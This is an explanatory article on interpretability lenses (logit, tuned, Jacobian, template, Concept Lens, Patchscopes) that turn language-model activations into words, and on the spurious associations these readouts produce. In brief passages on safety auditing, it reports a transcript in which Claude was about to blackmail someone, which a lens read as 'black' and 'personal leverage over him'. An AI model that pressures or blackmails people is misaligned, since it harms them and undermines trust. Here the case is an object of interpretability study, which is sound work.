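# Reading latent concepts in language models as words: the logit lens, its successors and the spurious associations they produce

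## What it means to read an activation as words

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. It computes these probabilities through dozens of layers of arithmetic. Each layer passes vectors to the next, often with thousands of unlabeled numbers for each word. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal mechanisms of neural networks, have several ways to interpret these vectors. One family of methods turns a vector into a readout, which is a ranked list of words from the model's own vocabulary.

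Readouts take little compute to produce and are often apt. They also include words for things the text never mentions, such as a city or a profession. The list alone doesn't show whether such a word is a fact the model has recalled and is about to use, a fact it has recalled but will not use, or a by-product of translating the activation into words.

### From text to scores

A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257 of them. Common words tend to be single tokens, and rarer ones take several. In *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on a browser tool for inspecting models, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum". A method that lists single tokens can show such a concept only as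 a fragment of its name or as a related word that has its own token.

For each token, the model looks up a starting vector, which has 1,600 entries in the largest GPT-2. Each layer then computes an update and adds it to the vector at that position. One part of the layer, attention, brings in information only from earlier positions, and the other part, a multilayer perceptron, works on each position separately. The running vector at one position is the residual stream, and its value after a particular layer is an activation. The activation at a person's name halfway through a sentence can therefore reflect everything up to the name but nothing after it, even if the rest of the sentence contains a question about that person.

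After the last layer, the final normalization rescales the vector to a standard size. GPT-2's version first subtracts the average of the entries, while many newer models skip the subtraction and only divide by the root mean square. Both versions then multiply each entry by a learned weight. The unembedding matrix, written W_U, has one row for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score, or logit, is the inner product of its row with the normalized vector, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. The score is high when the row and the vector point the same way, and a longer row makes it higher. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives the model's probabilities for the next token as positive numbers that sum to one. The model computes these probabilities at every position in the text but uses only those at the last position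 to choose what it writes next.

### The logit lens

Nothing in the unembedding step requires a vector from the last layer. An activation from layer 12 has as many entries as one from layer 48, so the same normalization and the same matrix will accept it. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, tried this on GPT-2 and called the method the logit lens. For an activation h at any layer, the readout is

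softmax(W_U norm(h))

sorted from the most probable token down. With h from the final layer the formula is the model's own output computation, so there the lens is exact, as *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) points out. That study asked models to label news as real or fake by answering A or B, and in the middle layers the top token was often an ordinary word instead of either letter. What the lens returns at an earlier layer is the prediction the model would make if every remaining layer added nothing.

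In the original demonstration, nostalgebraist ran a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper through the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. The results were shown in a table with a column for each token of the text and a row for each layer, and each cell held the top-ranked token at that point. These top-ranked tokens were generally nonsense in some very early layers (such as "Garland"), then words of the right part of speech or register, and then something close to the final prediction, often long before the last layer.

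Many of the wrong guesses at intermediate layers were sensible. After "GPT-3, an" the lens gave "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut", the start of "an autoregressive", it gave "oreceptor" before later layers switched to the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175" it gave "million", where the text has "billion" and GPT-2's final prediction was a comma. The top guess is only one of 50,257 tokens, so the post also tracked the rank of the model's final top token at each layer. By the middle layers, that token usually ranked near the top.

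One prompt in the post gave a different result. It contained a statement that people who say "plasma" sometimes mean a state of matter, followed by the start of a parallel sentence that called for the word again. GPT-2 predicted "plasma" correctly, but the word ranked poorly at that position until the last layers. At its first occurrence the word kept a strikingly good rank, which suggests that the model stored it there and retrieved it late. So a word can be missing from the list at one position while the model holds it at another. It can also be missing while the activation encodes it in a form the unembedding matrix does not pick up. Kongmanee (2025) ran the lens on a 12-layer GPT-2 and makes this second point in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*, noting that a poor logit-lens result does not rule out decoding the answer from that layer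 in another way.

The unembedding matrix is fitted to the last layer, but it can also produce meaningful token scores at an earlier layer, such as the twentieth, mostly because every layer adds its output to the residual stream. The final vector therefore equals the intermediate activation plus all the later updates. If we ignore normalization, each token's final score is likewise the sum of a part from the intermediate activation and a part from the later layers. The logit lens computes the first part.

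Addition alone does not make the subtotal readable as words. As nostalgebraist observed, a network could compute the same function as GPT-2 while rotating its vectors at every layer. The lens would then return gibberish, even though no information had been lost. Ordinary training makes such a network unlikely. When a layer only has to add a correction, it can easily learn to leave its input alone, so vectors tend to stay in one coordinate system. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, also favours many small corrections over a few big ones. But these are only tendencies, and in a 2021 follow-up on models from 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, nostalgebraist found that some of them became much easier to interpret with a modified decoder.

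The coordinates drift from layer to layer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic compared the logit lens with their Jacobian lens. Like the older tuned lens, the Jacobian lens inserts a correction for each layer before the unembedding step. The two lenses agreed closely in the last several layers but diverged in earlier ones, where only the Jacobian lens still found interpretable words. Even so, Gurnee and colleagues call the logit lens quite useful in practice.

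The unembedding matrix scores candidates for the *next* token, yet readouts contain words that nobody would expect next, such as a sport straight after an athlete's name. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, offers a conjecture about why in his contribution to Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In some contexts the model does output "basketball" next. If it represents the concept by the same direction wherever the concept comes up, the matrix's row for "basketball" will partly match that direction in the other contexts too.

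### A calculation by hand

Consider a toy model with a two-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of four tokens. The first coordinate grows with how much the context concerns sport, and the second with how much it concerns a city. Single coordinates in real models rarely have such clear meanings. In this toy model, the activation h = (7, 1) represents a context that is strongly about sport and slightly about a city.

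The root mean square of the entries is √((49 + 1) / 2) = 5, and dividing by it gives norm(h) = (1.4, 0.2). This example omits the normalization's learned weights. In the unembedding matrix, the row for "Chicago" is (1, 2), which is mostly city with some sport. Training could produce such a row if the city's name often appeared near its teams in the text.

| Token | Row of W_U | Score for h = (7, 1) | Probability | Score for h = (7, 0) |
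|---|---|---|---|---|
| basketball | (2, 0) | 2 × 1.4 + 0 × 0.2 = 2.8 | 72% | 2.83 |
| Chicago | (1, 2) | 1 × 1.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.8 | 26% | 1.41 |
| Paris | (−1, 2) | −1 × 1.4 + 2 × 0.2 = −1.0 | 1.6% | −1.41 |
| violin | (−2, 0) | −2 × 1.4 + 0 × 0.2 = −2.8 | 0.3% | −2.83 |

For the probabilities, raise *e* to each score, which gives about 16.4, 6.05, 0.37 and 0.06, and divide each by their total, 22.9.

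"Chicago" comes second mainly because of the sport coordinate, which contributes 1.4 of its 1.8 points, so its rank does not show that the activation is partly about Chicago. If we delete the city coordinate, so that h = (7, 0), normalization gives (1.41, 0), and the last column of the table has the same four words in the same order. The probability of "Chicago" falls only from 26 to 19 per cent, even though the activation now contains nothing about any city.

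Because normalization divides out the length of h, a faint activation and a strong one in the same direction produce identical lists. And since the probabilities always sum to one, some word always ranks first, even if h is random noise. Early layers of real models seem to come close to that case. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) sorted tokens by frequency and found that the logit lens's top-ranked tokens in early layers came mostly from outside the thousand most frequent. The likeliest explanation the paper offers is that this group is the biggest, with tens of thousands of tokens; tokens chosen at random would also come mostly from it.

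### How "Chicago" might get onto the list

In this constructed example, a model reads "Scottie Pippen tied his shoes and picked up the" and continues with "ball". At the last token of Pippen's name, in a middle layer, the invented readout begins with "basketball", "NBA" and "Chicago". Pippen spent most of his career with the Chicago Bulls, but the text mentions neither the team nor the city.

"Chicago" may be a **used association**, meaning that the model has recalled where Pippen played and its output depends on that fact. Changing the city in the activation would then change the continuation. This is hard to believe for the word "ball", but it would be natural if the text were "Scottie Pippen won six titles with the".

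"Chicago" may instead be a **carried association**, meaning that the activation encodes the fact about Chicago but the model would have produced "ball" without it. Carried associations are probably common, because the model can't access the rest of the sentence when it processes the name, so it retrieves any facts there before the text determines which ones it will need. Nanda describes recall for Michael Jordan this way, with "Chicago" retrieved alongside "basketball". An association is therefore used or unused only with respect to a particular output. The fact about Chicago, which plays no part in producing "ball", may determine the answer to a question two sentences later.

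The third possibility is a **readout artefact**, as with h = (7, 0) above, where the activation encodes basketball and the row for "Chicago" happens to point partly in that direction. This case is hard to detect because Pippen did play for Chicago, so anyone who checks the list against an encyclopedia will count the word as a success for the lens. If we replaced him with Larry Bird, who played for Boston, the same artefact would still put "Chicago" on the list, but the error would be easy to see.

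A **spurious reading**, by contrast, is an error that a person makes in interpreting the list. Someone sees "Chicago" and infers that the sentence is set there, or that the model is working out where Pippen plays. Artefacts can lead to this error, and true associations perhaps even more so, since a correct fact is more persuasive than a stray word. Even an association that the model uses can mislead. If the model uses "Chicago" only to arrive at "Bulls", a reader who decides that the story takes place in Illinois is still wrong. Such a mistake matters little when the subject is a basketball player. But Gurnee and colleagues also use the Jacobian lens to audit models for safety, where the words of interest include "leverage" and "manipulation", and a spurious reading there means wrongly accusing a model of misconduct. Nanda expects many false positives from that lens, and allows for both errors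 in the method and misinterpretation by the people who use it.

To tell an artefact from something the activation encodes, one can analyse the decoder mathematically, feed it activations that should not produce the word (Larry Bird's, or random ones), or test it on tasks whose intermediate answers are known. A separate decoder, such as a probe, can also help. Probes are small classifiers trained on activations, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes how researchers used them between 2016 and 2019 to build a rich catalogue of the information activations contain. It adds that one must still be careful about what to conclude from the presence of information. If a probe recovered "Chicago", that would be evidence that the activation carries the association, but it would not show whether the model uses it.

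Interventions can test whether a model uses what an activation encodes. Lincroft and colleagues ran a simple one on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the logit lens at "Tower" in layer 20 ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. They copied that activation into the same layer of a second run, on "The Colosseum is in the city of", at the last token of "Colosseum", and the prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris". Something in the copied vector therefore affected the output, but because they copied the whole vector, the result does not show that the part read as "France" caused the change. A swap intervention is narrower because it exchanges only the direction for one concept with the direction for another. If the swap does not change the output, the model may still carry the association, or the association may be an artefact, and the experiment alone cannot distinguish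 the two. Spurious readings need a different kind of test, because they are conclusions a person draws. Researchers can plant a hidden property in a model, give the readouts to an investigator who does not know what it is, and check whether the investigator names it correctly.

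## How the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens compute their words

The logit lens depends on all layers sharing roughly the same coordinates. GPT-2 meets this condition well enough for readable lists, but several later models do not. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) tried the lens on BLOOM, an open multilingual model, and on the 125-million-parameter version of Meta's OPT. In more than half of each model's layers, the top-ranked token was often the input token at that position. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model in the style of GPT-3, even a version of the lens that keeps the model's last layer gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

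Even where the lists look reasonable, they are biased towards certain words. Belrose and colleagues averaged the logit lens's probabilities over a large sample of text and compared them with the average of the model's own final probabilities. They measured the gap as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. An unbiased lens would give each token the same average probability as the model does, so the divergence would be zero. For GPT-Neo-2.7B it was about 4 or 5 bits at most layers. The same measure between Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which is 75 times as large, is 0.0068 bits. The lens therefore gives some tokens far too much probability on average, and a word that ranks high for this reason is a readout artefact.

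### A learned correction for each layer

Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens is meant to fix a problem with the logit lens, which in effect sets all the later layers' updates to zero. If those layers add much the same vector to every activation, it is better to add that typical vector, written as a constant b_ℓ for each layer ℓ.

A constant cannot correct for a change of coordinates. In Pythia 12B, two entries of the activation vary so much from layer 4 onwards that they swamp the others. Even without these outliers, the entries vary together in different patterns at different layers, and the patterns grow less alike as the layers get further apart. So the tuned lens also multiplies the activation by a learned matrix A_ℓ before it applies the usual decoder:

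softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ))

An affine map multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector. For the largest GPT-2, the matrix A_ℓ has 1,600 × 1,600 entries, or about 2.6 million. A separately learned unembedding matrix for each layer would have about 80 million entries.

To train the map, Belrose and colleagues left the language model unchanged and ran it on ordinary text. They adjusted A_ℓ and b_ℓ to reduce the KL divergence between the tuned lens's distribution and the model's final one at each position. They started each A_ℓ at the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is, and took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The training target is the model's own prediction rather than the true next word, so learning patterns in the text that the model hasn't learned would not reduce the loss.

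On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens, with much lower perplexity, and had much less bias. A map trained for one layer usually worked almost as well on nearby layers. Maps trained on Meta's LLaMA 13B also worked nearly as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. The directions that most affected the lens's output also tended to have a large effect on the model's output, which is some evidence that the lens relies on features the model uses.

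These gains are mostly in predicting the model's output, and a lens that predicts the output well can hide a latent concept. Suppose a middle layer encodes "Mars" as a step towards the answer "red". The model will output "red", so training pushes the tuned lens to list "red" as early as possible. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a prompt with these intermediate and final answers. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the model's depth onwards. It included "Mars" in some layers, but below words for the output. The Jacobian lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

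They also found that in the first third of the model, almost the whole difference between the tuned lens and the logit lens came from b_ℓ. When they removed b_ℓ, the two lenses gave nearly the same distributions. Since b_ℓ is the same for every text, whatever the tuned lens gained in those layers didn't come from reading the activation.

### From a small nudge to a list of words

Gurnee and colleagues derive the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, without a training target. They use the effect that a slight change in the activation at one layer and position would have on which words the model is more likely to produce, at that position or later in the text.

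Take an activation h at layer ℓ and position t, and add a small vector δ to it. The remaining layers then compute slightly different final activations at position t and at later positions, which can draw on position t through attention. Earlier positions stay as they were. If δ is small enough, the change at a position t′ is very nearly a matrix times δ:

change in h_final,t′ ≈ (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) δ

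The matrix in brackets is the Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number of the final activation changes as the j-th number of h changes. Multiplying the result by W_U turns it into changes in the token scores, if we ignore the final normalization.

This Jacobian describes one pair of positions in one prompt. The lens uses an average:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

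Gurnee and colleagues took 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, from text resembling a model's pretraining data. Their published pseudocode adds up the effects on all later positions before it averages over t, and Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, write the formula with that sum. For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues measured the effects at the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes put more noise into the lists. The computation needs one backward pass through the model for each entry of the activation vector, for every prompt, but afterwards a single matrix per layer serves for any text. The readout is

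softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

J_ℓ describes how the later layers respond, on average, to a small change in the activation h, but the lens multiplies it by the whole of h. The product J_ℓ h is what h would contribute if the later layers responded to all of it as they do to a small change. This is a large extrapolation in early layers, because most of the network comes after them.

The logit lens is the special case of the Jacobian lens in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix I. If the later layers added nothing, a change of δ in h would change the final activation at the same position by exactly δ. In a real model, the Jacobian at that position is I plus a term for how δ alters the later updates, and the logit lens leaves out that term. The two lenses agree near the end of the model because few updates remain.

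The J-lens also works for nostalgebraist's hypothetical network that rotates its vectors at every layer. If a matrix M changes the coordinates at layer ℓ, the activation becomes M h. Murphy and Brostow show that the average Jacobian becomes J_ℓ M⁻¹, where M⁻¹ undoes M. Multiplying the two still gives J_ℓ h, so the list of words stays the same.

Multiplying W_U by J_ℓ gives a matrix whose rows are the J-lens vectors, one for each token. A token's score is, up to the final normalization, the inner product of its J-lens vector with h. The J-lens vector for "basketball" at layer 20 is therefore the direction in which a small change to the activation at layer 20 most increases the score of "basketball", on average, at that position and later ones. Researchers can also use these vectors to change activations, as in swap interventions.

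Later positions matter because a recalled fact, such as an athlete's sport, is seldom the next word but may well come up several words later. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Nanda concludes from Gurnee and colleagues' comparison of variants that most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens comes from these later positions. In that comparison, a J-lens restricted to the same position did only slightly better than the logit lens, although its word lists reportedly looked better in the late-middle layers.

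### What the average removes

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to say a word with how the model uses the concept in that prompt. For example, a prompt might tell the model to reply "left" if an athlete plays basketball and "right" otherwise. Pushing the activations slightly in the basketball direction then makes "left" more likely, so a lens built from this prompt alone would translate basketball as "left".

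Perhaps one prompt in a thousand has such a rule, so averaging over the prompts shrinks its effect on "left" to a thousandth of its size. The effect on "basketball" remains because it recurs in any text where the word could plausibly come up. Gurnee and colleagues therefore call the concepts on the list verbalizable, meaning that the model could output them if the occasion arose, even if it never does in this text.

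But the average keeps any effect that recurs across prompts, so if pushing the activation towards basketball also raises the score of "Chicago" in many of them, "Chicago" remains too. The result also depends on which prompts are used. *Sparse Readout Prism*, which presents a method for decomposing the unembedding matrix without any text, found that lenses fitted on English and on Chinese can give different languages for the same activation.

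### Derivative against regression

Both lenses multiply h by a matrix before decoding it, so it isn't obvious why the tuned lens should skip ahead to the output and the J-lens should not. Nanda explains the difference by comparing a derivative with a linear regression, which fits the straight-line relationship that best predicts one set of numbers from another. Regression gives the best guess at the final activation for contexts in which the model represents basketball, and that guess includes whatever the later layers usually compute in such contexts. A derivative gives the effect of adding a tiny bit more basketball to an arbitrary context. This addition is too small to switch on further processing, so on Nanda's account the J-lens mostly shows what is in the activation now.

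A toy model illustrates the difference. At some middle layer, its activation has a sport coordinate s, which is 1 in texts about basketball and 0 in other texts. The two kinds of text are equally common. Every basketball text in the toy corpus is also about Chicago, but the model has not yet computed the city at this layer. The later layers leave s unchanged and use it to compute a city coordinate with a switch, which outputs 0 when s is below 0.4, rises linearly to 2 at s = 0.6, and stays at 2 for larger s. The final activation, written as (sport, city), is therefore (0, 0) for other texts and (1, 2) for basketball texts. The row of W_U for "basketball" is (1, 0) and the row for "Chicago" is (0, 1), so each word's score equals one coordinate. We omit normalization, which would not change the order of the words here.

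Regression fits a line through the observed points. As s goes from 0 to 1, the sport coordinate goes from 0 to 1 and the city coordinate from 0 to 2, so the fitted slopes are 1 and 2. The derivative is the slope at each point itself. The sport slope is 1 everywhere, but the switch is flat at both s = 0 and s = 1, so the city slope is 0 in every text and averages 0.

| Map applied to s = 1 | Score of "basketball" | Score of "Chicago" | Top of the list |
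|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2 × 1 = 2 | Chicago |
| Average derivative | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 × 1 = 0 | basketball |

Regression reproduces the model's final output exactly, so a tuned lens trained on these texts would also rank "Chicago" first. This ranking correctly predicts the output but misdescribes this layer, because the activation contains no city.

The two maps differ in this example because of the switch, since co-occurrence alone would not make them differ. Suppose the activation already had separate coordinates for sport and city, and the later layers passed both on unchanged. Regression could then separate their effects as long as some texts had one without the other, and both maps would give the same list. The maps also differ when the later layers use attention to copy the city from an earlier position in the text. The derivative holds earlier positions fixed, so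 it does not link the sport coordinate to "Chicago", but regression does because the two occur together in the corpus.

The derivative can also introduce a spurious association. Suppose that the later layers add two units of city for each unit of sport, with no switch. Then both slopes for the city are 2, and the J-lens puts "Chicago" first for an activation that encodes only basketball. This would be a readout artefact, and averaging over more prompts would not remove it. So Nanda's account holds for associations that later layers compute by switching something on, but not for those they compute in proportion to the input. How much of a real model's recall is of each kind has to be measured.

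### When the two maps coincide

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, work out when the average derivative equals the regression slope. They treat the average of the final activations at the current and later positions as a function f(h) of the intermediate activation. The best straight-line predictor of f(h), in the sense of the smallest average squared error, has the slope

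W* = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

where Cov(h) is the matrix of covariances among the entries of h, and Cov(f(h), h) holds the covariances between outputs and inputs. This formula needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

To connect it with the derivative, they use integration by parts. Write p(h) for the probability density of activations, and s(h) for the gradient of log p(h), which points towards where activations become more common. If f is differentiable and does not grow too fast, then

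average of the Jacobian of f = −average of f(h) s(h)ᵀ

The average slope of f thus depends on how f(h) covaries with s(h), which is determined by the shape of the distribution. For a normal distribution with mean μ, s(h) is linear in h and equals −Cov(h)⁻¹(h − μ). Substituting this into the right-hand side gives Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹, which is W*. So if the activations are normally distributed with an invertible covariance matrix, the average Jacobian is exactly the regression slope, even if f is nonlinear.

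In the toy model, s was always 0 or 1, which is far from a normal distribution. Suppose s instead follows a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, both 0.5. About 16 per cent of activations then land between 0.4 and 0.6, where the switch has a slope of 10, so the average city slope is 0.16 × 10 = 1.6, the same as the regression slope. For s = 1, the J-lens now scores "Chicago" at 1.6 and "basketball" at 1, so it skips ahead just as regression does. The J-lens formula still leaves out the constant of about 0.2 that regression would add to the city score.

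Yan and colleagues call the difference between the slopes a bias of the J-lens because they treat the best linear predictor as the ideal. That seems to be the wrong ideal for finding latent concepts. If activations were normally distributed and f captured everything, the J-lens would have the same slopes as a regression, and Nanda's reason for preferring it would disappear. Part of its advantage must come from departures from these conditions, which are treated as error in the theorem. The theorem also assumes that the final activation depends on h alone, but in a real model it also depends on other positions. If the model fetched a city from an earlier position, the two maps would differ even with normally distributed activations.

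Real activations depart from the normal distribution, sometimes in unhelpful ways. In *J-lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a J-lens that kept only its largest entries gave just nine different top-ranked tokens across all the prompts, all of them generic filler. The post attributes this to a few entries of GPT-2's activations that have extreme values.

A linear map also can't follow a curved function, whatever its slope. Yan and colleagues measured the resulting error in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, along with the error from non-normal activations, and both shrank towards the last layer. They use this to explain why J-lens lists are mostly noise in early layers. Gurnee and colleagues had left open whether the lens causes this noise or whether early layers contain nothing that the model could put into words. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* also treats the lens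 as a likely cause and presents a modified version, the R-lens, that reportedly finds relevant concepts the J-lens misses entirely, so at least some of the J-lens's failures to find concepts come from the method.

Yan and colleagues then measured which pairs of positions dominate the average. For each pair they computed the squared size of the Jacobian, which they call its energy, and found that a small share of pairs held most of the total. Some of these pairs lie on the diagonal, where t′ is equal or close to t. These concern the next few tokens, and Yan and colleagues call them short horizons. The other pairs involve particular positions that influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones, which they link to what they call sparse concepts. So a J-lens list is partly a forecast of the next few tokens and partly a list of concepts available further on.

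The two parts were hard to separate. When Yan and colleagues removed the diagonal pairs, the lens became worse at predicting the next token, as expected, but it also found fewer intermediate answers. Keeping only the 10 or 20 per cent of pairs with the most energy helped the lens find more of these answers on average. Yan and colleagues describe the paper as work in progress, and they tested one model.

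### Sparse decomposition and the J-space

Each token in a ranked list is scored separately, so several words may score well because of the same part of the activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also use sparse decomposition, which rebuilds the activation as a sum of a few J-lens vectors with non-negative coefficients. The words for these vectors form a shorter and usually less repetitive list than the ranked one.

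The result is not unique, because there are more J-lens vectors than dimensions (about 31 times as many in the largest GPT-2). Mathematicians call such a set overcomplete. Two dimensions and three vectors are enough to show the problem. Let the J-lens vector for "basketball" be (1, 0), for "Chicago" (0, 1) and for "Bulls" (1, 1). The activation (2, 1) is then

2 × basketball + 1 × Chicago, or
1 × basketball + 1 × Bulls

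Both sums equal the same activation exactly and both use two words, so a preference for short sums does not decide between them. Any weighted average of the two is also exact but uses three words. Ranking the words by their inner product with the activation puts "Bulls" first at 3, "basketball" second at 2 and "Chicago" third at 1, even though one of the exact sums does not use "Bulls".

An algorithm called gradient pursuit chooses the words by adding vectors one at a time and adjusting their coefficients. When two inventories fit the activation equally well, the result depends on this procedure. An inventory may therefore include "Chicago" even if another that fits equally well does not.

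The J-space is the set of all sums of this kind that use at most k vectors. Gurnee and colleagues usually set k at 25 or less. Without the limit, the J-space would include almost any activation, and the concept would be uninformative. The J-space is a union of cones, one for each choice of k vectors. It isn't a linear subspace, since adding two of its points may give a sum that needs up to 2k vectors. Murphy and Brostow use "J-space" more loosely for the geometry of all the J-lens vectors together.

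To get the figure of 25, Gurnee and colleagues added J-lens vectors to the sum until the next one improved the fit no more than a random direction would. In Sonnet 4.5, they reached that point almost at once in the first third of the layers and after a median of about 25 vectors in the layers from about 38 to 92. Several of these vectors may together represent one broader concept, so 25 vectors need not mean 25 separate ideas. For instance, after the model had read only the word "shark" in a list, the J-lens readout already included "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean".

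Those vectors never explained more than 10 per cent of the activation's variance beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. Much of the rest of the activation seems to be bookkeeping, such as whether a token is the first digit of a page range in a citation, but some of it represents concepts with ordinary English names, such as past tense. Gurnee and colleagues trained a probe for past tense and removed its J-space component. A past-tense sentence still raised the probe's value by about six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens list. When they asked the model to imagine that a present-tense sentence was in the past tense, "past" rose on the list, but the probe's value hardly changed because it depended on the actual tense of the text.

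### Concepts that take more than one token

Like the logit lens, the J-lens scores single tokens, so it shows longer concepts only in fragments. On a transcript in which Claude was about to blackmail someone, Gurnee and colleagues found the fragments "black" and "ext" at the top. For photosynthesis, the closest token was "phot". Readers have to complete the words themselves, which can introduce another spurious reading, because "black" might begin "blackmail", "black hole" or "black coffee".

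Adding up the tokens' vectors does not solve this, because the sum is the same for "black hole" and "hole black", as Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) point out in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*. Taking a derivative is also awkward, because the probability of the second token depends on the model having already produced the first.

Gurnee and colleagues' extension, the template lens, avoids derivatives. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it. The researchers averaged the activations at the end of those passages, subtracted the average for all the other words, and multiplied by the inverse of the covariance matrix. This gives the direction that best separates contexts where the model is about to say the word from contexts where it is not. By the theorem that Yan and colleagues use, the template lens approximates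 the J-lens if activations are normally distributed, but they are not. The template lens sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does, which fits the argument that regression-like methods pick up what comes later. A few words also ranked near the top on many transcripts where they had no evident relevance, and the researchers deleted them from the vocabulary.

The template lens needs a list of entries chosen in advance. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public collection of lens files, includes a template lens for Qwen3.6-27B with entries such as "ice cream" and "New Zealand". Gurnee and colleagues also built an oracle lens to avoid relying on a fixed list. One trained model proposes phrases, another turns each phrase into a vector like those in the template lens, and the method keeps the phrases whose vectors best add up to the activation. At the sign-off of an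 email in the blackmail transcript, it produced "personal leverage over him". But it requires training two extra models, and its phrases explained on average only 31 per cent of the activation's variance, measured after rescaling so that all directions had equal spread.

Gong and colleagues' method, Concept Lens, needs less preparation. It first takes tokens from the J-lens list as possible beginnings of a phrase, then gives the model the original prompt with each beginning and has it complete the phrase. In their example, the prompt to Llama-3.1-8B describes the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the unstated intermediate answer is "black hole". At layer 24 the J-lens ranks "black" eighth, and the model extends it to several phrases, including "black hole".

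The second step computes a vector for each proposed phrase. The model reads an instruction to remember the phrase, followed by the unrelated sentence "The capital of France is Paris." The researchers collect the activations from that sentence and subtract the part that is common to all phrases, which leaves the part specific to this one. They then find the vector at the layer of interest that would have the same effect through the J-lens, and rank the phrase by how closely this vector's effect matches that of the original activation. Phrases and single tokens are ranked together, and in the example "black hole" comes first.

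To check the vectors, Gong and colleagues split each of 500 single-token words into two pieces (such as "air" and "port") and derived a vector from the pieces. For every model, at least 98 per cent of these vectors were closer to the J-lens vector of the original word than to that of any other word in the set. Concept Lens is weaker at proposing candidate phrases. It ranked the right phrase in the top ten more often than the template lens did, but it often failed to propose that phrase at all, and results improved greatly when the researchers added it to the candidates by hand.

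A proposed phrase may come from the prompt rather than the activation. Given the original prompt and the right first token, the model completed the intended concept 89.9 per cent of the time, so it can produce "black hole" by solving the riddle again from the text, whatever the activation at layer 24 encodes. To guard against this, Concept Lens ranks phrases without using the probability the model assigned to them. A phrase that the model made up from the prompt should then score poorly unless it matches the activation. But the match only measures similarity between directions, so a phrase on the right topic could rank well without being the concept that the activation encodes.

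## Readouts in which a model or a text corpus does the decoding

Concept Lens uses a language model only to propose phrases. In other methods, a language model writes the whole description in ordinary sentences, which are easier to read than a list of tokens and can name things that have no token of their own. But the model that decodes the activation can add facts it learned in training. If it learned where Scottie Pippen played, it can write "Chicago" once it detects his name, whether or not the activation encodes the city.

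### Patchscopes

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, take an activation from one prompt and insert it into another that asks for a description. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the source prompt and save the activation at one layer and position, such as the last token of a name.
2. Transform the saved vector if necessary, for instance with an affine map when a different model will do the decoding.
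3. Run the decoding model on a target prompt with a placeholder, such as "Tell me facts about x", up to a chosen layer.
4. Replace the activation at "x" with the saved vector and let the model continue writing.

The target prompt contains none of the source text, so the description can depend on that text only through the one vector. The logit lens is the special case in which the vector goes unchanged into the last layer, and the tuned lens applies an affine map first. Inserting the vector earlier means more of the network can process it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a target prompt made of repetitions (a word, an arrow, the same word again) in four models. From layer 10 onwards, this method recovered the model's top prediction more often than either lens.

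The extra layers can also add information, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge. In one of their tests, the target prompt was "The largest city in x", and the inserted activation came from the last token of "United States". If the model continues with "New York City", the activation evidently encoded the country. But the model may have retrieved the city only after the insertion, as it would if someone had typed the country's name.

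The Patchscopes paper compared its method with a linear probe in twelve tests of this kind on GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. Patchscopes did significantly better on six of them. It identified a country's currency correctly 51 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for the probe. Part of that gap may come from the later layers recalling the fact, which a probe can't do. The scoring also favoured Patchscopes, because an answer counted as correct if it appeared for any choice of target layer, while the probe had one guess.

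### "Diana, Princess of Wales", layer by layer

The best-known example from the paper uses Vicuna 13B. The target prompt lists three names with short descriptions and ends with the placeholder, so the model continues with a description of whatever the inserted vector represents. The source prompt is "Diana, Princess of Wales", and the activation comes from its last token. Ghandeharioun and colleagues got these descriptions from the first six layers:

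| Layer | Description, in short | What it fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | a country in the United Kingdom | Wales |
| 3 | a country in Europe | Wales |
| 4 | a title of female sovereigns and queens consort | Princess of Wales, no particular person |
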